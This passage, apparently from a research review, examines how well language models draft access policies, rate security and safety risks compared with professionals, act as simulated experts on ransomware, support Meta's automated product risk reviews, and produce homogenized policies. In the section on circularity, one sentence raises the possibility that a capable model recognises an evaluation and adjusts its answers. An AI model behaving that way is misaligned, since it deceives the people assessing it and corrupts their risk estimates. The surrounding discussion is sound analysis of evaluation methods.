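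Using more sources also made a large difference. On 12 Cedar applications, policies based on all the sources matched 91.9% of the tests, compared with 63.8% for policies based only on the code and 57.9% for those based only on the documentation. The tests also drew on all the sources, which favours policies based on all of them, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 30 points. A deployer who asks a model for access rules should therefore supply the comments and documentation as well as the code.

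Tests based on the same evidence as the policy can't reveal what that evidence lacks. In a photo-sharing application, the developers' policy let one named user view an album called DoePublicPhotos. The generated policy let every logged-in user view it and passed all 16 tests. Mostofa and colleagues count this as a sensible generalisation, and the album's name suggests they are right. But if the developers had meant to share a private album with one person, the same change would have exposed it to every logged-in user, and the policy might still have passed the tests.

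The developers' policies were an imperfect standard. Between 40.6% and 55.7% of them failed their language's validity check, depending on the language. Some of these failures were unrelated to who gets access. For example, one monitoring platform's four policy files became valid once the researchers added a missing configuration file.

A more demanding check is possible when someone can state the limits that a policy must respect. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system with a formal checker, a program that covers every possible request rather than a few examples. If the policy breaks a limit, the checker returns a specific request that breaks it. In one case, it found that a producer who wasn't a member of the band could download a track before its release. The model can then tighten the rule, and a person who has never learned Cedar, the language the policy is written in, can see what was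 wrong. The checker can't catch this error unless someone has stated that only band members may have the track early.

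## How severe models judge a risk to be, compared with security professionals

A threat model can list every threat an expert would list and still rate some of them too low. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) found that language models rated the same risks much lower than people did.

The researchers invented a supplier that needed access to a medium-sized company's network and data. For each of the 18 CIS Controls, a widely used set of security measures from the Center for Internet Security, they wrote a question and the supplier's answer. On incident response, for example, the supplier said it had a designated team, trained it regularly and documented every incident. Fifty professionals and five models played the company's security analyst and rated each answer from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk). Each model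 rated the answers five times in separate conversations, and the researchers averaged its ratings.

| Rater | Average rating | Below all professionals by | Correlation with all professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 professionals | 3.60 | | |
| 32 senior staff and specialists | 3.87 | | |
| 18 less senior staff | 3.12 | | |
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 | 1.73 | 0.80 |
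| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 | 1.87 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 | 1.91 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 | 2.10 | 0.71 |
| Average of the five models | 1.94 | 1.66 | 0.81 |

Pinto and colleagues checked the gap with paired t-tests, which compare two sets of ratings question by question:

t = average gap ÷ (standard deviation of the gaps ÷ √number of questions)

For the five-model average, the test statistic is 1.66 ÷ (0.54 ÷ √18), or about 13, which would almost never occur by chance. Each model also differed significantly from the professionals as a group. The exception was the comparison between ChatGPT and the less senior staff alone, where the gap was only 0.20 and not significant (p = 0.32), although the paper's text reports every p-value as below 0.001.

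The test shows that the gap is consistent across questions, but it does not account for how much the professionals disagreed with one another. Their ratings on a typical question had a standard deviation of 2.44, which is larger than the gap, so many of them probably rated the supplier as low as the models did.

### Where the gap was widest

Pinto and colleagues report that models and security professionals differed most on internal matters such as asset inventories, where the models rated incomplete coverage as less severe. The gap was smaller for third-party risks, so the researchers suggest that models may understand external threats better.

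The ratings for individual questions only partly fit this explanation. The hardware inventory had the largest gap (2.52), but the supplier had said that this inventory covered about 98% of its equipment. The software inventory, which covered only 85% and relied on manual updates, had a gap of 1.24 and received the models' highest rating. The smallest gap (0.28) was for staff security training, which is also an internal matter, and the next smallest (0.86) was for third-party management.

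The models seem to have reacted to weaknesses visible in the text, such as the 85% or training only once a year. When an answer had no obvious flaw, the models' average rating fell to between 1 and 2, while the professionals' average never fell below 2.9. The professionals may have doubted the supplier's word, which would be sensible. The researchers deliberately made the answers mostly positive because real suppliers describe themselves that way. However, people also tend to avoid the ends of a rating scale, which could produce the same pattern even if the professionals had no extra insight.

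### When a low rating changes the priorities

The harm from underrating depends on whether the models underrate all risks equally. The table shows six of the 18 controls. The middle column gives the professionals' rating minus the average gap of 1.66, which is what the models' rating would be if they underrated every risk equally. The last column gives the models' actual average rating.

| Control | Professionals | Uniformly 1.66 lower | Models |
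|---|---|---|---|
| Software inventory | 5.50 (1st) | 3.84 (1st) | 4.26 (1st) |
| Vulnerability management | 4.50 (2nd) | 2.84 (2nd) | 2.58 (3rd) |
| Staff security training | 3.80 (3rd) | 2.14 (3rd) | 3.52 (2nd) |
| Hardware inventory | 3.70 (4th) | 2.04 (4th) | 1.18 (6th) |
| Data management | 3.40 (5th) | 1.74 (5th) | 1.92 (4th) |
| Granting access | 3.10 (6th) | 1.44 (6th) | 1.62 (5th) |

A company with time to question the supplier about four of these controls would choose the same four from either of the first two columns. It would ask about data management instead of the hardware inventory if it used the models' ratings. Among all 18 controls, the hardware inventory ties for sixth in the professionals' ratings and is 17th in the models'. The middle of the professionals' ranking is uncertain, though, because a difference of 0.3 between two averages means little when 50 people disagree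 this much.

Underrating every risk by the same amount is harmless only if the company uses the ratings only to rank the risks. Many companies use a fixed cut-off instead. If this company investigated every control rated 3 or higher, the professionals' ratings would flag 17 of the 18 controls and the models' ratings would flag three. Subtracting 1.66 from every professional rating would leave only one control at 3 or higher.

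A high correlation is therefore limited reassurance. It would be just as high if the models underrated every risk by the same amount, and a single item can inflate it. The software inventory ranks first in both the professionals' average and the five-model average, and without that question the correlation between the two averages drops from 0.81 to about 0.66.

Models can rank risks correctly by severity when the differences are large. In *CAPSafe* (2026), two models scored the severity of physical hazards, and people agreed with the resulting order in 93.3% of 30 pairs. Each pair contained hazards from different severity levels, which made the comparison fairly easy.

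### Whether the professionals were right

Pinto and colleagues say that the models "underestimated" risk, which assumes that the professionals' ratings were correct. Nobody can check that assumption against real outcomes, because the supplier is fictional. Only 21 of the 50 participants worked in information security, and the rest came mostly from other areas of technology. The senior group's higher ratings might reflect experience of suppliers whose good answers turned out to be false. They might also reflect that senior staff take the blame when something goes wrong.

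Car safety offers a stronger baseline, though it still rests on judgment. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard cases from industrial projects. Certified engineers had rated each case under ISO 26262, a standard with written definitions for judging exposure, severity and the driver's ability to stay in control. Two engineers reviewed every case and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior colleague settled the rest.

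The models rated 14.9% of the cases that needed a special safety level as needing none. Asking them to write out their reasoning first, a natural way to get a more careful rating, raised this to 41.0%. For cases at the highest level in the data, the figure rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Without the written reasoning, no model got more than 42% of the safety levels right, so most of the mistakes were of other kinds. All the cases involved one malfunction, unintended acceleration or torque.

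### Simulated experts on ransomware

An earlier result appears to contradict these findings. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) studied how much AI would help criminals who attack small businesses with ransomware. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed them and revised them. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Its probability estimates, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%.

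That figure covers only part of the calculation. The model of the attack multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

For the other three factors, the simulated experts often gave lower figures than the humans, by as much as 70%. Total risk is the product of all four factors, so if the probability is right but each of the other three is half what it should be, the total is an eighth of the correct figure. In the study, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

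The simulated experts also varied less than the humans, a possible sign of homogenization. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the humans put more weight on extreme losses, but the simulated experts showed no clear trend.

Some of the simulated experts' estimates fell when the AI could solve a harder task. This seems illogical, because the prompt said that the AI could solve all the easier tasks too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have judged how relevant each task was to the attack, or that the ranking of the tasks by difficulty was wrong. The humans also made mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for attackers without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that estimate.

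### Why both results can hold

The supplier's raters had to turn a few sentences into a number on a scale labelled only at its ends, so one person's 4 could be another's 2. The ransomware estimators, by contrast, had defined quantities and a starting figure for each. If a step already succeeds 60% of the time without AI, and AI can only help, a sensible estimate lies between 60% and 100%, which leaves people and models little room to disagree. The number of attackers has no such upper limit, and the simulated experts did give lower estimates for it.

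How a model's risk estimates compare with professionals' varies greatly with the task. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the supplier's risks at about half the professionals' level. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used the same model to repeat an earlier study in which two groups of experts estimated the chance that an attacker with AI would succeed in developing malware. There, the model's estimates differed by 12.8 percentage points on average from those of the group with the higher figures, and were systematically higher. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points on average, so even expert estimates depend heavily on who takes part.

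A greater general tolerance for risk probably doesn't explain the models' low ratings. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) found that 29 models were slightly more risk-averse than 547 people.

The text a model reads may matter more. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight mostly older models 240 reports of software flaws. The people who found the flaws wrote the reports, and they typically earn more for severe flaws. Under every prompt, the models rated at least 45% of the flaws above the severity score that the finder and the software's maker had agreed on. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. The models often treated what a flaw "could lead to" as something the report had shown.

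Models gave high ratings to alarming reports and low ratings to a reassuring supplier. No experiment has compared the two situations directly, but a small test by Feng and colleagues also suggests that the way a risk is described affects its rating. One report showed that a user could change an account's email address without a password. A recent model assumed that an attacker could take over the account, which the report never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1 out of 10. When the researchers separated the finder's claims from the finder's observations, the score fell to 4.2. Shedlend's product team would probably describe its own app in reassuring terms, so a model that rates the app's risks from that description might rate them too low.

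An ambiguous question can also produce a low estimate. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both models put the average ransom too low. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000. The researchers wanted an estimate of the amount paid by victims who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each group had started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000. After the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median. A deployer who sees a surprisingly low rating should therefore read the model's reasoning before deciding that it has dismissed the risk.

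### The objection of circularity

Murray and colleagues used simulated experts because real ones are scarce. They approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. To cover a single scenario in full, each expert has to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the study's other eight scenarios, the model made all the estimates of AI's effect, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

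*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, objects that this approach estimates risk using the same kind of system as the one under assessment. If Claude misjudges what models like Claude can do for a criminal, its risk estimate will contain the same mistake. A more capable model might also recognise that it is taking part in an evaluation and adjust its answers. Several of the paper's authors, including Malcolm Murray, also worked on the ransomware study.

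The objection applies to some of a deployer's risks more than others. If a model rates the chance that thieves will keep borrowed tools, it is rating people's behavior, so the rating isn't particularly circular. But the model behind Shedlend's chatbot might also rate the risk that the chatbot gives dangerous advice about a saw. If it wrongly classes that advice as safe, it will probably rate the risk as low.

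Asking several models may not solve the problem, because they may share the same mistake. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), models gave an average probability of 10.2%, and nine in ten answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts disagree much more. The models may have learned the same figure from similar training data, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right.

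Jackson and colleagues call for combining the models' estimates with human oversight and testing them more rigorously, rather than for people to stop using simulated experts. Human experts who understand both AI and the relevant field are rare and expensive, and groups of them disagree, so the human baseline is uncertain too.

One such test uses questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz asked models to predict an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the scores of other agents. The predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated closely with the real scores (0.91 to 0.98), but were little better than noise when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark. This is good evidence that the models can use relevant information, but weaker evidence that they can estimate the number of ransomware gangs or the damage those gangs would do, because nobody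 has the true figures.

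## Meta's use of AI in its product risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, now uses AI for part of the risk assessment of new products and features. The drafts in these experiments, by contrast, did not decide whether a real product could launch. Meta says AI has made its reviews faster and more accurate, but its public accounts include no figures on what the AI misses. The case therefore shows much more about how a large company organises such a system than about how well it works.

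### From human approval to an instant decision

Citing internal company documents, the US broadcaster NPR reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, people had carried out almost all of them. Meta uses these reviews to judge whether a product change could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. Under the old process, an update could not reach users until risk assessors approved it.

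According to a slide describing the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists the areas of risk and the requirements for addressing them. Before launch, the team verifies that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, for example when a project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides when it happens.

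Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". The documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews in AI safety, youth risk and integrity, Meta's term for matters such as violent content and falsehoods. Both can be true, since a small change to a teenager's settings page may well be low-risk. But in these areas, wrongly classing a project as low-risk could do serious harm.

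The European Union is a partial exception. An internal announcement said that Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and user data in the EU. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* says that the changes would not apply to EU risk assessments, but Allyn and Bond write only that EU users could be "somewhat insulated". Their wording is safer, because staff in Ireland could make the final decision and still work from a form that AI had filled in.

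Meta has a separate plan to automate content review. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that AI would take over work from outside moderators, and MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported in June that language models would handle more of the review requests that now go to people. Those systems judge whether a post or ad breaks existing rules, while the risk reviews determine what a product needs before launch, so accuracy figures for one programme are weak evidence of the other's accuracy.

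### Who makes the decision

Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, gave the company's fullest account of its AI-assisted reviews in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (March 2026). He writes that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and that experts often spent hours gathering information and completing forms before a review could start. AI now fills in much of the paperwork, identifies the requirements that apply, and scans proposals and code for problems.

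Earlier accounts describe the division of work differently. CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* cites a June 2025 post by Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, about a tool that flags requirements. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) relays a New York Times report on job cuts in October 2025.

| Account | What the automated system does | What people do |
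|---|---|---|
| Slide reported by Allyn and Bond, May 2025 | Gives an instant decision in most cases | Review some projects, such as those with new risks |
| Sherman's post, cited by CPO Magazine, June 2025 | Flags legal and policy requirements | Make the decisions about risk |
| The Week, October 2025 | Reviews low-risk updates | Audit those reviews later, and review high or novel risks themselves |
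| Protti, March 2026 | Does a first pass in most cases | Check it for accuracy and concentrate on novel, high-impact cases |

The process may have changed over time, or the accounts may describe different parts of it. Either way, flagging requirements can amount to deciding which risks are addressed. If a team is allowed to launch once it has met everything on the list, a risk with no requirement on the list gets no attention.

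It is also unclear how much of the system is a language model. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* points out that the published parts of Protti's October memo mention automation, not AI, so some of the system could be ordinary software that matches answers to rules. Protti's later post attributes the first pass to AI but does not name a model. Results from the experiments on language models may therefore apply to only part of the process.

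According to Meta's *Privacy progress update*, the company has put hundreds of reusable requirements into its review system, such as deleting a user's data within a set period after a request. If these don't cover a new product, senior experts decide what it needs, and Meta turns their decisions into further requirements.

### What Meta's agreement with the FTC demands

Meta is legally required to do privacy reviews. In 2012, Facebook settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had shared people's information with outside developers despite users' privacy settings. In 2019, the government alleged that Facebook had violated that settlement, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter terms.

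Those terms are in the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020). Before launching any new or modified product that uses people's information, Meta must assess the privacy risks, the safeguards and whether it has told users enough, and then record its decision. Meta must also write a report on each product that poses a material risk, including any directed at minors. The report must list known safeguards that Meta chose not to use and explain why.

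The provision on reviews does not require a person to conduct them, so automating them does not obviously breach it. An automated review must still assess everything the order lists.

The order also covers less than Meta's programme. Both use the word "integrity", but in the order it means protecting information from unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification. Meta could comply fully with the order even if its reviews missed a feature that spreads falsehoods or encourages teenagers to diet.

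### The case for automating reviews

The best argument for the system is the volume of work. Meta reports an average of 1,800 reviews a month, or more than 80 every working day. A fixed requirement also applies equally to similar projects that two reviewers might treat differently. Protti adds that AI lets Meta monitor changes in the hundreds of data protection laws around the world and update its products. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company wanting both speed and quality will need more AI, with human checks.

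Automation could also find problems earlier. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, issued in 2023, alleges that coding errors in Messenger Kids let children talk to people their parents had not approved. One error affected group chats from June 2018 to July 2019. A reviewer reading a description of the product would probably not have found it, because the product was supposed to allow only approved contacts. A tool that checks code as engineers write it might have found it, although Protti's post gives no example of Meta's tool catching an error.

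An independent assessor who examined Meta's older, manual privacy programme from October 2020 to April 2021 found that the foundations were in place, but that its "gaps and weaknesses" required substantial further work. Radical Compliance considers it plausible that Meta has since improved its processes enough to need fewer people.

Meta's claim that automation frees experts for difficult cases is harder to assess. Meta cut more than 100 people from the risk organisation in October 2025, so it used at least some of the time saved to reduce staff. The remaining experts may still have more time for each novel project, depending on how many they receive.

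### The critics' case

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments became "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta says in its privacy update that privacy is a core component of engineers' performance evaluations, but a team with a deadline still has a reason to describe its project as routine. Krieger accepted that automation could streamline reviews but warned that quality would suffer if Meta automated too much.

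Other critics care more about who can stop a launch. A former executive told NPR that launching more products with less "scrutiny and opposition" creates higher risks. EMARKETER cites a February 2025 report in The Information that privacy teams might lose authority over decisions to delay launches. A more accurate model would not resolve this objection, because someone would still need the authority to withhold approval when the product team disagrees with the requirements.

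The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, objects to the use of AI itself. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI can only repeat patterns from past assessments and therefore cannot identify new risks. They write that a model trained on Meta's record would learn to approve whatever Meta had approved before. Their example is an internal policy that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

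The general claim is too strong, because the professionals who reviewed AHA!'s model-written harms found some they thought they would have missed. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also don't show that Meta trains its system on past approvals. But their concern applies to the requirements, which Meta builds partly from past decisions. If senior experts accept a harmful feature once, the resulting requirement could allow it in later products.

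The chatbot policy is also evidence against relying on Meta's staff. EPIC says the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved it, along with its chief ethicist. EPIC therefore wants regulators to require risk assessments and wants companies to publish them, so that outsiders can examine the reasoning.

### Where a risk could drop out

The published descriptions suggest several points at which the process could miss a risk. These points come from analysing the design, not from known failures at Meta. Suppose Shedlend copies the process and plans a feature that shows members which neighbours own a particular tool and when they are usually home to hand it over.

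The questionnaire asks whether the feature collects new personal data. The team truthfully answers no, because Shedlend already stores addresses and handover times. But a thief who sees them together can tell where the expensive tools are and when the house is likely to be empty. If no question asks about combining existing data, this risk may never reach the rest of the process. Having AI fill in the form from the team's own documents would not help if the team had not thought of the problem.

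The library of requirements could lack a needed requirement even if the form were complete. Shedlend's library has requirements for consent and deletion, but none about revealing when someone is out. Meta sends products that its requirements don't cover to senior experts, but a person or system has to notice the gap first. Shedlend's feature matches several existing requirements, so it appears to be covered. A system that applies the library consistently would then repeat the omission for every similar feature.

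Next, the system has to sort projects into low and high risk. It bases this on a description by the team that wants to launch, and models can rely too heavily on such descriptions, as their low ratings of the invented supplier's risks suggest. A mistake at this stage is especially serious because people might not look at the project until after launch.

Meta told NPR that it audits automated decisions, but the value of an audit depends on how many decisions it checks. If 90% of Meta's roughly 21,600 reviews a year were automated, that would be about 19,400 reviews. If one in 200 of these missed a serious risk, about 97 projects would be affected. An audit of 300 of the automated reviews, chosen at random, would have a 22% chance of finding none of those projects (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22), even if the auditors recognised every risk they saw. The error rate and the audit size are invented because Meta's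 accounts include neither.

Finally, an expert who receives a filled-in form may check only what is on it. Protti says that experts are "double checking for accuracy", but every line of Shedlend's form is accurate, so this check could miss the burglary risk that the form leaves out. Taboola's reviewers also rated the drafted finance rules highly, although the draft worked poorly in use. A reviewer who thinks about the feature before opening the form is more likely to notice the burglary risk.

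### What outsiders can check

In an October 2025 memo, Protti claimed "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", and he made a similar claim in a 2026 post. Neither the published parts of the memo nor the post includes an error rate. The most useful figure would be the number of serious risks that people and the automated system each missed when separately reviewing the same random sample of projects. It would also help to know how often experts disagree with a low-risk rating and how often product teams ask for a human review.

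Meta has published outcomes for a different automated system, which reviews changes to its software code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that the system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. Engineers reversed these changes a third as often as other changes, and production incidents occurred a fiftieth as often. The comparison favors the system because it is designed to approve low-risk changes. Missed product risks are also harder to count, because the harm may take years to appear. But Meta could at least publish how often its human and automated risk reviews disagree.

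Regulators' actions against Meta aren't necessarily relevant to its product risk reviews. For instance, on 3 December 2026, AFP's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026) reported an EU accusation about advertising on the two platforms. Weak ad screening could let scam ads through even if every product review had been sound.

The FTC's 2020 order provides a more direct check by requiring an independent assessor to examine Meta's privacy programme every two years. The assessor may not rely mainly on management's assertions and must separately evaluate any safeguard that Meta changes during that period. Under the order's timetable, the period that covers most of the 2025 roll-out ends around April 2027, and the assessment is due within 60 days after that.

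The public may not see much of it. The FTC released the assessor's first report with redactions, which Meta said protected confidential commercial information, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. The FTC also blacked out the findings on privacy review in the public version of its 2023 order to show cause. As a result, even the record of how well people did the job is largely unavailable for comparison with AI.

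## Whether drafts for different products come out alike

Meta applies one library of requirements to thousands of projects, so a gap in the library affects every project that relies on it. Companies that draft policies with the same few models could also end up with the same gaps, even if they never agreed on a common text. Whether they do depends on how much drafts change with the product, which is one of three comparisons that people describe as homogenization.

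| Comparison | Example | What high similarity would show |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one product, several drafts | The same model writes Shedlend's moderation rules five times | Another draft adds little |
| Several models, one product | Models from three vendors each write Shedlend's rules | Changing vendor adds little |
| One model, several products | The same model writes rules for Shedlend, a babysitting app and a dating site | The rules may not fit the product |

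Five drafts for Shedlend may all allow axes and ban fireworks because those are the right rules for Shedlend. The low variation among the simulated ransomware experts also came from asking one model repeatedly about one case. Only a comparison of drafts for different products can show that policies are becoming less suited to their products, and this kind of comparison has the least evidence.

### What the similarity figures measure

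The best-known measurements come from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They chose 100 real chatbot requests that have many good answers, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. An embedding model turned every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Cosine similarity then compares two answers, *a* and *b*:

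similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The similarity score is 1 when the vectors for two texts point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of the Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

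Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues say these pairs only illustrate the scale and are not a matched baseline. Two answers to the same request score higher partly because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in the original answers in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. So models do repeat ideas, but the raw scores exaggerate how often.

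The same problem would affect policies. Rules for Shedlend and for a dating site are both lists of prohibitions in similar official language, so they could get a high similarity score even if they forbid different things. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) found a case of this in programming contests. The wording of submitted code had become more alike, but the paper found no evidence that the approaches had converged.

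Asking for a list may bring out less obvious ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river. Of the 37 different comparisons in the answers, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. This is encouraging for risk assessments, which are already lists, but five models gave most of the answers with several metaphors.

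Neither study had a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some answers from crowd workers but suspected that language models had written most of them. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tasks were much more alike than people's.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, had 18 models rank the sentences in 120 web documents by importance and compared the results with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. On a typical document, where each reader or model picked 14 of 70 sentences, two readers shared about 4 and two leading models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5) shared about 9. After the researchers corrected for sentence position and length, the median pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers. Two models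 from 2026 also agreed about three times as much as two from 2024.

Writing a risk assessment is more like choosing what matters in a document than like inventing a metaphor. But the models all had the same instruction, while the readers had none. The researchers also kept each model's top-ranked sentences but a random selection of each reader's highlights. When they treated both the same way, the gap between the two leading models and the readers halved. The result is a reason not to expect too much from using a second vendor's model to check the first, but it doesn't show whether either model would write different rules for a different product.

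### One model advising many organisations

The nearest evidence comes from business strategy. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked seven models to choose between two strategies, such as competing on price or offering something distinctive. The models mostly favoured the same fashionable option. The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials with ChatGPT, varying the organisation, from banks and hospitals to startups and nonprofits, and the amount of detail about it. Describing the organisation changed the share of answers that favoured the usual option by only 11% on average, and sometimes increased it.

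This is the right comparison, but choosing between two strategies is much simpler than drafting a safety policy. The researchers also don't report what human advisers would have recommended to the same organisations, and those advisers may also tell nearly everyone to be distinctive.

Other evidence suggests that context can make a large difference. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) reports that describing an organisation's culture substantially changed models' answers about sustainability, and that the same model could assess different organisations very differently. In the experiments in *IDEAFix* (2026), specific briefs made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas from different models still stayed within a shared range, which could reconcile the two findings. A detailed description of Shedlend might therefore produce rules that mention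 drills and sheds, but few that an ordinary marketplace would lack.

Risk lists could also become alike because models accept too many irrelevant risks. The model that Tirupathi and colleagues tested accepted about a quarter of them, and with the same wording, their system for finding published evidence did no better. If two products had no risks in common, a model with that error rate would still put about a quarter of each product's risks on the other's list. This would add to the generic items that critics of single-model risk lists already complain about.

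No published experiment appears to have had one model draft moderation rules, privacy policies or risk lists for several products and compared the drafts with experts' versions. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity* (2025) says that model-written privacy policies are often vague and frequently fail to mention third-party software that collects users' data, but this is a general claim, and the paper does not compare products. The idea that safety policies are becoming more alike is therefore inferred from other kinds of text. It is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect is.

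### Rules that belong to one community

A generic draft could leave out norms that only some online communities have. *Let Community Rules Be Reflected in Online Content Moderation* (2024) describes three levels of norms: macro norms apply to every community, meso norms to a group of communities, and micro norms to just one. Suppose Shedlend opens discussion groups for its members. A ban on threats would be a macro norm, and a ban on advice about removing safety guards might be a meso norm for all the groups that discuss power tools. A micro norm might be one woodturning group's rule allowing photos of hand injuries if the person explains what went wrong, because members learn from them.

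A model asked to write rules for a woodturning group would probably include the first two. It might well ban the photos as graphic content, since nothing in the request suggests that this group wants them. The group made its rule because members once argued about a particular photo and decided that the warning was worth the unpleasantness.

Neumann and colleagues argue that moderation depends on this kind of discussion as well as on written rules. Volunteers talk through difficult cases, members appeal decisions, and the rules change as the community does. If a general model applies the rules from a prompt, volunteers get less practice and gradually lose the expertise they need to improve the rules. They may also reword a rule because the model misreads it, even though members understood it. Some moderators keep their prompts secret so that people can't easily get around them, so members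 can't see the rules the model applies.

Neumann and colleagues make a conceptual argument about applying rules, not one based on an experiment. They accept that AI can assist people who make the decisions. Part of the argument also applies to drafting. If a woodturning group adopts a draft that looks complete, it might never discuss injury photos, and its moderators would then have no shared reason to make an exception for the first useful photo.

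Giving a model the community's own rules helps only if the model can apply them. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) cites a test by Kolla and colleagues on nine Reddit communities, in which a model that had the rules caught only 43% of violations, though it left 92% of acceptable posts alone. Newer models probably do better, but they would still need someone to write down the local rules.

People may not notice that a rule is missing, because a finished draft is easy to accept. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk in websites that people create by telling a model what they want. In one example, models justified a minimalist layout as a Japanese preference, although Japanese web design often favours dense information. The paper recommends that the model ask about its assumptions and offer alternatives before it produces the final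 version. For the woodturning group, one question about whether members may post injuries would reveal the local rule.

### Why some similarity is useful

Macro norms ought to be alike. Someone who joins several groups shouldn't have to learn a different definition of a threat in each one, and a regulator can compare companies more easily when their policies cover the same subjects in similar terms. A small deployer is also better off with a standard rule than with none.

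People copy policies too. The risk sections in Rao and colleagues' model cards were mostly copied. Anyone who claims that models make policies more alike has to use that level of copying as the baseline, rather than assume that every company would otherwise write its own.

Privacy policies assembled from standard text may be more complete than others. Nenadic, Rodriguez and Calandrino (2025), in *Overcoming Language Barriers*, examined 14,333 policies from websites aimed at users in Switzerland or the EU. Of these, 2,020 were labelled as coming from an automated generator, which asks the website's owner some questions and then assembles a policy. None of the generators' providers publicly mentioned generative AI, and the researchers assume that the generators combine prewritten clauses. On average, the generated policies contained 72.7% of the seven disclosures the researchers looked for,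 compared with 67.3% for the others. The generated policies were also 15 percentage points more likely to mention the right to complain to a regulator.

A gap in a generator's standard text can end up in most of the policies made with it. Of the 156 policies that named the generator eRecht24, 92.3% contained an identical passage about users' rights that left out both the right to complain and the right to transfer one's data to another service. EU law requires policies to mention both, and eRecht24's checklist had included this requirement since at least 2022, but most of the websites had apparently never updated their text. Another generator, PrivacyBee, also put an identical paragraph in most of its policies (88.3%), but that paragraph was good, and nearly all of its policies disclosed both rights.

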